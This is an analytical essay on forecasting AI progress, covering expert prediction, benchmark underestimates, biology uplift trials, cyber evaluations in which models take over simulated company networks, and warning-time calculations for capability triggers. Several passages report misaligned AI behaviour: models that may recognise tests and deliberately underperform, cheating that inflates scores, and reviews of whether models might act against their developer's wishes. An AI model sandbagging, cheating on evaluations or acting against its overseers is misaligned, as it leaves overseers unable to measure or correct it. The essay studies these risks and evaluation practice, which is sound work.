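The psychologist James Shanteau compared fields where experts judge well with fields where they judge badly. Experts tend to do well when they judge things rather than human behaviour, when those things stay the same, and when the task repeats. Feedback also helps, as does being able to break the problem into parts and check judgements by objective analysis. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had disagreed for years about how far to trust expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on two main conditions for trusting it. The environment must have regular patterns, and people must be able to learn them through long practice with prompt feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but stock picking and long-range political forecasting mostly do not.

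Armstrong and Sotala applied Shanteau's list to dates for human-level AI and found good reason to expect poor forecasts. Feedback takes a long time, the event happens at most once, and experts disagree about what the problem consists of. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores fits the list's favourable conditions much better. There are many benchmarks, results arrive within months, and forecasters can examine compute, data and training methods separately. Todd corrected two mistakes in his method after a year of such feedback.

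AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that expert prediction can work very well in science, as when physicists predicted the Higgs boson, but it is hard to know how well it works for AI. Predicted dates for human-level AI differ by a century or so, so many must be wrong, although their average could still be informative. Apart from the very oldest, older and newer forecasts have fairly similar distributions. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that forecasters are not responding much to new information.

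A task can move from one side of Shanteau's list to the other. A comment on *Competence in experts summary* gives the example of metallurgy, which has changed greatly over the last thousand years. Forecasters of general capability have made a similar change by measuring time horizons and ECI scores, so they now learn within months how wrong they were. But faster feedback meets only one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. If AI is speeding up AI research, the patterns are changing, and experience from 2024 may be a poor guide to 2027.

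Superforecasters' record is hard to explain with Shanteau's distinction between things and behaviour. They built their reputations by predicting politics, which is all behaviour, and did worst on AI benchmarks. Feedback probably explains their record better. They practised on questions that resolve within months, usually with little change, so they learned to stay close to the historical rate. That habit works badly when a score can rise from 7% to 50% in a day.

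### Is AI an exception?

Forecasters disagree about whether these errors point to a problem specific to AI. Alexander calls the field a "forecasting anomaly". AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but Alexander writes that the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. Other experts he mentions don't think there is a problem. They could be right if a few surprises account for most of the misses.

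People who think forecasters habitually underestimate AI progress can cite misses by very different groups: Hypermind's forecasters on MATH in 2021, superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament, the expert panel in 2025, and the top forecasters who gave a Millennium solution 5% in summer 2026. AI forecasters made the last of these errors too, so human psychology cannot be the whole explanation, although the systems may have absorbed people's assumptions from their training text. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period of relatively slow technological change, as startups adapted to low interest rates.

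The choice of forecasters matters as well. The same post describes the forecasting group Samotsvety as more bullish on AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but Samotsvety had also been far too cautious about the MATH benchmark.

Eight conspicuous underestimates (MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Olympiad gold, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's 80% time horizon and the Millennium problem) may reflect only two developments, the jump in language models' abilities in 2022 and the reasoning models that followed from late 2024. If the median forecasts were unbiased, the chance that all eight outcomes would beat the median is 1 in 256 if the outcomes were independent, but 1 in 4 if they reflect only two independent developments. Todd's record is also consistent with a few correlated surprises. Of five forecasts with ranges, three were still within range and two were much too low, both on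 problems with checkable answers.

Forecasting may also look better in other fields than it really is. *Hurdles of using forecasting* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who forecasts 2% every year scores slightly worse under the Brier score than someone who forecasts zero. After 49 years without a catastrophe, their squared errors add up to 0.02 and 0. If the catastrophe comes in the 50th year, the totals become 0.98 and 1.00, so the better forecaster leads by only 0.02. Perhaps forecasts look worse in AI because its rare events have already happened.

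Alexander's "every year" is too strong. Steinhardt's group forecast the 2023 scores quite well, and AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks for 2025. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found progress slower than *AI 2027* had predicted, and driverless cars took longer than their makers had forecast. However, the Hypermind forecasters' 90% ranges missed twice, and superforecasters considered an Olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely. One shared cause can make many forecasts fail together, but a calibrated forecaster should not often give that cause such low odds, so correlation cannot explain all the misses. The misses cited here are among the worst and were picked afterwards, so a fair test would include every AI question the same people answered. On present evidence, forecasters more likely than not have a habit of underestimating AI in mathematics and programming, but the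 case for a general habit is much weaker.

The two explanations imply different corrections. A forecaster who habitually underestimates the pace of progress should move the central estimate earlier, perhaps from ten years away to five. One who has been surprised by rare breakthroughs might keep the central estimate at ten years but raise the probability of reaching the milestone within two years from 2% to 10%.

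The 2022 tournament also asked some broad questions that are still open. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the five domain experts who answered gave 9%. Their median dates for advanced AI were 2060 and 2046, respectively. If Bostrom affirms it by 2030, the two groups will get Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.83, and it will be much harder to argue that the underestimates were confined to mathematics and programming.

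## Forecasting dangerous capabilities

AI companies track dangerous capabilities in fields such as biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. If forecasters underestimate AI in these fields as they have in mathematics and programming, companies and governments will prepare too late. Most forecasts of AI performance on tests of hazardous knowledge and skills have been too low. But when researchers measured how much AI helped novices in a real laboratory, it helped less than forecasters had expected. Nobody can yet check forecasts of the worst harms. Because forecasts have been wrong in both directions, a predicted date alone is a weak basis for preparation. Safeguards that start when a model reaches a measured level of capability depend less on predicting the date, although faster progress leaves less time between the warning and the danger.

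### Test scores, uplift and harm

A forecast about AI and biological weapons might concern a score on a virology test, the uplift a novice gets from AI, or an epidemic. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person attempting something harmful can do with AI than without it. These targets differ in most of the features that made other AI forecasts easier or harder.

| Feature | Test score | Uplift to a person | Actual harm |
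|---|---|---|---|
| Measured series | Usually, with a new point for each model | Hardly any, because trials are rare | None for the worst harms |
| Agreed endpoint | Yes | Only within one trial | Yes for deaths, less so for AI's part in them |
| Checkable answers | Yes | Yes, if someone runs a trial | Partly |
| Developers optimising | Sometimes, as when cyber skill comes with programming skill | Not directly | No |
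| Short lead time | Often | Sometimes | Seldom, since events may be centuries apart |
| Little dependence on people's decisions | Yes | Partly | No |

A developer can quickly test a new model and score its answers against a key. To measure uplift, researchers have to recruit people, give AI to a random half of them and wait weeks for the results. They also need a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and the result depends on who takes part and what other tools they have. For harm to occur, someone also has to want to cause it, get the materials and avoid being caught, so a model could offer large uplift for years before anyone misused it.

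### Biology: too low for the test, too high for the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. It asked about 13 abilities that language models might acquire. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this only after 2030. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The typical forecast was therefore more than five years too late.

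*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them on matched questions. The forecasters had little to extrapolate from because the test was new. They also didn't know what score AI had to reach, because nobody had measured how well a team of virologists would do. When researchers measured this, they found that AI had already matched the team.

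The same participants also forecast actual harm. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI has now matched them, but when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was again 0.3%, even though their definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that AI passing a test can seem more alarming beforehand than afterwards.

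Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs will not settle which figure is right. The chance of ten years without one is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten years without an epidemic would favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.13.

Uplift is easier to check. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The trial randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, which ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76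 without it.

Parry and colleagues had asked their respondents to predict these results. The last column shows each group's median forecast for people with AI divided by its median forecast for people without AI.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All respondents' forecast | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
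| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately and virologists least accurately, probably because virologists forgot how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. The trial had so few successes that its 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI, expressed as a ratio, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all three forecasts. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' implied ratio is the nearest to that estimate, so they may have been the best at predicting how much AI would help. The implied ratio is only a rough guide, however, because it comes from dividing one median by another.

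There were other signs of modest help. Among people with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give beginners a large uplift over eight weeks. It does not cover skilled people, longer attempts or the models of late 2026.

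After learning the result, respondents lowered their median risk of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They predicted that in a repeat of the trial, 7% of the people with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Going from 5.2% to 11% is a gain of about 0.16 a year in log-odds, a tenth of the rate at which scores rose on the MATH benchmark. Manual skill may well improve that slowly, since a model cannot do the physical work for people. But the low result had just surprised the respondents, and they may have overcorrected.

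Even specialists sometimes treat a test score as a measure of uplift. Epoch AI refers to what appears to be the study by Williams and colleagues as evidence that experts drastically underestimated uplift, but the study compared the experts' forecasts with a test result. SecureBio, which created the virology test with the Center for AI Safety, is more careful and calls the relation between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question in its *2025 in Review*.

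### Risk levels that a company sets for itself

AI Digest's 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. At the time, OpenAI's framework had four categories, each with levels from low to critical.

| Category | Change asked about | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
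| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

The three forecasts with an outcome have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Nearly two thirds of the total error comes from the biological category. Three questions are weak evidence of a habit of underestimating, because events with these probabilities would all happen 12% of the time even if they were independent.

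Epoch AI attributes the biological miss to the wording of OpenAI's criteria for the high level. A model could meet them either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that new kinds of threat were unlikely. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but gave too little weight to the second condition, which GPT-5.2 seems to have met. Some respondents also thought OpenAI would avoid raising its own risk levels.

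These were forecasts of a company's judgement, not of measured uplift. The laboratory trial and Epoch AI's assessment can both be correct, because the trial found no significant benefit for beginners from models released by mid-2025, while the assessment concerns a later model and relies on OpenAI's own classification. The date when a company raises its risk level doesn't establish when AI will make a biological attack easier, since a cautious company will raise the level before it has proof.

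### Cyber: from competition problems to whole networks

Forecasters did worse on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, than on any other benchmark in the AI Digest survey. Its tasks come from professional competitions in which people look for weaknesses in computer programs. The best score was 35% when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual best score was 82%. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.1, about twice the 1.1 that forecasters expected.

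Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the miss in the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave. Some did not extrapolate from past scores and argued only that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, because a high score would suggest that a model could carry out attacks and would bring more scrutiny. A forecast of a published score has to account for the chance that the company publishes it, and this second group underestimated that chance rather than AI's capabilities.

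The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, measures cyber skill by the length in hours of the tasks a model can complete, as METR does for software. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. A separate study by the research firm Lyptus, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The studies agree that growth sped up, but their figures would lead forecasters to very different dates.

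Competition problems test one skill at a time, so AISI also built simulated company networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. The easiest network is small and weakly defended, and taking it over requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An early version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten. The later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

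AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". AISI had begun building the harder networks only after its April results, so Zero Energy lasted less than eight months.

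The result overstates the danger in some ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might notice the intrusion and respond. But these conditions do not explain why one generation of models always failed and the next always succeeded.

Compounding errors may explain part of it, because a small gain in reliability at each step can turn regular failure into regular success over a long chain of steps. AISI also counts how many steps each model completes on the easiest network, so forecasters can extrapolate from a partial score, as they could from chess ratings.

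### Scores that are too low or arrive too late

Extrapolating these results requires knowing what current models can do, and published scores often understate it. Elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best out of a model, makes a large difference. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that by the start of 2026, agents would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with the best available methods. The actual best score was 80.9%. The gap between the two forecasts is 1.7 in log-odds, about as much as MATH scores gained in a typical year, so a test with weak elicitation can make a model look a year behind its real ability.

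Computing budgets have a similar effect. AISI's February estimate used a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An attacker with money would use more. For competition tasks, AISI has allowed up to 50 million. AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level tasks with the larger budget, and that no model could solve any before April 2025.

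Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to July, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which would make its score too low when accuracy matters most. Cheating, which METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, inflates scores instead.

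Some evidence reaches forecasters late or not at all. AISI's February estimate was internal, and by the time AISI published it, two models had exceeded it. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That motive is reasonable, but it means evidence about acceleration is likely to stay secret when it is informative.

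Even if capabilities are scored perfectly, a threshold can change before the forecast resolves. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so nobody will ever score the 40% forecast. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card listed biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the tracked capabilities. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, two years after its models had been at the lowest. OpenAI revised the framework in between, so the change can't be read as a rise of three levels on a single scale. In its August report, Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

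A company may have good reasons for such changes, since early definitions were often vague, but it also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Question writers can avoid part of the problem by copying the old wording in full and asking an independent judge to apply it. Safety policies need a similar safeguard, because a threshold is no use as a warning if the company changes it whenever a model approaches it.

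### How much warning a trigger gives

Warning time is the time between the first usable evidence that a dangerous capability is near and the capability's arrival. Companies try to create it by setting a trigger below the dangerous level. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some field at a time horizon of 40 hours, and a company sets its trigger at 10 hours. The horizon has to double twice to go from 10 hours to 40, which takes 14 months if it doubles every seven months and eight months if it doubles every four.

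Part of that time is lost before anyone notices. If a company tests every three months, a model could pass the trigger the day after a test, and the company would find out three months later. The guaranteed warning is therefore

$$W = nD - I$$

where *n* is the number of doublings between trigger and danger, *D* is the doubling time and *I* is the interval between tests. The table uses a two-doubling margin and tests every three months. It also assumes, for illustration, that safeguards take six months to prepare.

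| Doubling time | From trigger to danger | Warning after the wait for a test | Time left once safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 16 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 9.4 months | 6.4 months | Under two weeks |
| 4 months | 8 months | 5 months | Safeguards are a month late |

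A company that chose its margin in November 2025 would have thought it had seven months to spare. Under AISI's new estimate three months later, it would have had almost no time to spare, and the next two models exceeded that estimate as well. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the company would need a margin of 2.25 doublings to have safeguards ready in time, which puts the trigger at about a fifth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every eight months, a trigger at just under half that level would be enough. If weak elicitation makes the measured horizon half the true one, the company's margin shrinks by another doubling.

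The formula also treats progress as continuous, but companies release models one at a time. If a new model is two doublings ahead of the last, capability jumps from just below the trigger to the dangerous level with no model in between. On Zero Energy, the last model that failed gave AISI little sign that the next would succeed every time.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that triggers depend on precursors, which are weaker abilities that appear before the dangerous one. Triggers fail if tests are too far apart, or if the dangerous ability arrives without the expected precursor. *Declare and Justify* (2024) adds that one underlying advance might produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together, and argues that developers should openly state their assumptions about precursors so that others can challenge them.

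In biology, the precursor seems to have come first. AI passed the virology test by April 2025, and the trial that summer found no large uplift. The length of the gap will remain unknown until a trial does find a large uplift. In cyber, progress from a weakly defended network to AISI's hardest took under eight months. A two-doubling margin gives about that much warning at the faster rate, before subtracting any time for testing or preparation.

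### Dates, triggers and frequent tests

A forecast that gives a date is still useful for decisions that take years, such as training specialists or passing laws, but it is a poor way to decide when safeguards should start. A government that relied on the 2025 biology forecasts would have planned for after 2030, while one that had tied safeguards to results on the virology test would have acted in April 2025. The second approach requires running the test and measuring virologists for comparison, without forecasting a date.

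Forecasts also help a company decide how far below the dangerous level of capability to set its trigger. The company has to estimate the doubling time and should allow for the possibility that the true one is shorter. AISI's two revisions within months are a reason to plan for faster growth than the latest published trend. Testing more often also helps, but going from quarterly to monthly tests adds only two months of warning, while a drop in the doubling time from seven months to four removes six.

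The automation of AI research is the hardest case because there is no agreed test for when it has happened. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but criticized the evidence. The survey was small, it asked questions that people answer unreliably, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, so acting only after full automation could be too late.

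In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. The review appeared almost four months after the date it assessed, which is about one doubling at recent rates. If outsiders are still debating an early warning one doubling later, half of a two-doubling margin is already gone. Forecasts would not have helped much. Under a forecasting model from August, the AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's evidence in November had a less than 4% chance of happening.

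METR's October review covered a different danger, that Anthropic's models might themselves act against the company's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

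A safety argument that relies on limited capability stops working when capability grows, so it needs an expiry date. Setting that date requires a forecast of general capability, which has been the hardest kind to get right. Anthropic could rely less on the date by repeating the assessment for every substantially stronger model, but if a review takes three months, the company will often have replaced the model before the review ends.

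The main objection to early triggers is that they block too much beneficial use. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to about 50 companies because of its cyber capabilities, and some critics called the restriction overblown or a publicity move. The model was also useful for defence. According to The Decoder, the companies with access found thousands of serious weaknesses in a few weeks, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year. Companies without access had to wait while their own weaknesses went unfound.

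The virology test supports the critics' case in another field. A rule restricting models once they matched the virologists would have taken effect in April 2025, but models from that summer gave beginners no large uplift. The rule would have denied users some legitimate help with biology while making the public little safer. Restrictions would bring more benefit if the uplift were real. The experts in the 2025 study put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They estimated that better protection against misuse of the models, together with mandatory screening of orders for genetic material, would reduce that risk to 0.4%. For an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, the difference is 850 expected deaths a year.

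A trigger that gives months of warning also puts safeguards in place months before anyone needs them. A margin of two doublings means 14 months of early restrictions when the doubling time is seven months, and eight months when it is four. Fast progress therefore makes early triggers less burdensome as well as more necessary.

A company can further reduce the harm from a false alarm by making the trigger start preparation instead of restriction. Once a model passes the trigger, the company builds safeguards, tests more often and perhaps pays for an uplift trial, but keeps the model available until it nears the dangerous level. A false alarm then uses money and staff time, but the public can still use the model. This works in biology, where a trial can show whether a model with a high score helps people do laboratory work. It works less well in cyber, where one generation of models failed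 AISI's hardest test and the next passed it every time. In cyber, a company has better reason to restrict a new model first and widen access as defenders fix the vulnerabilities it finds.
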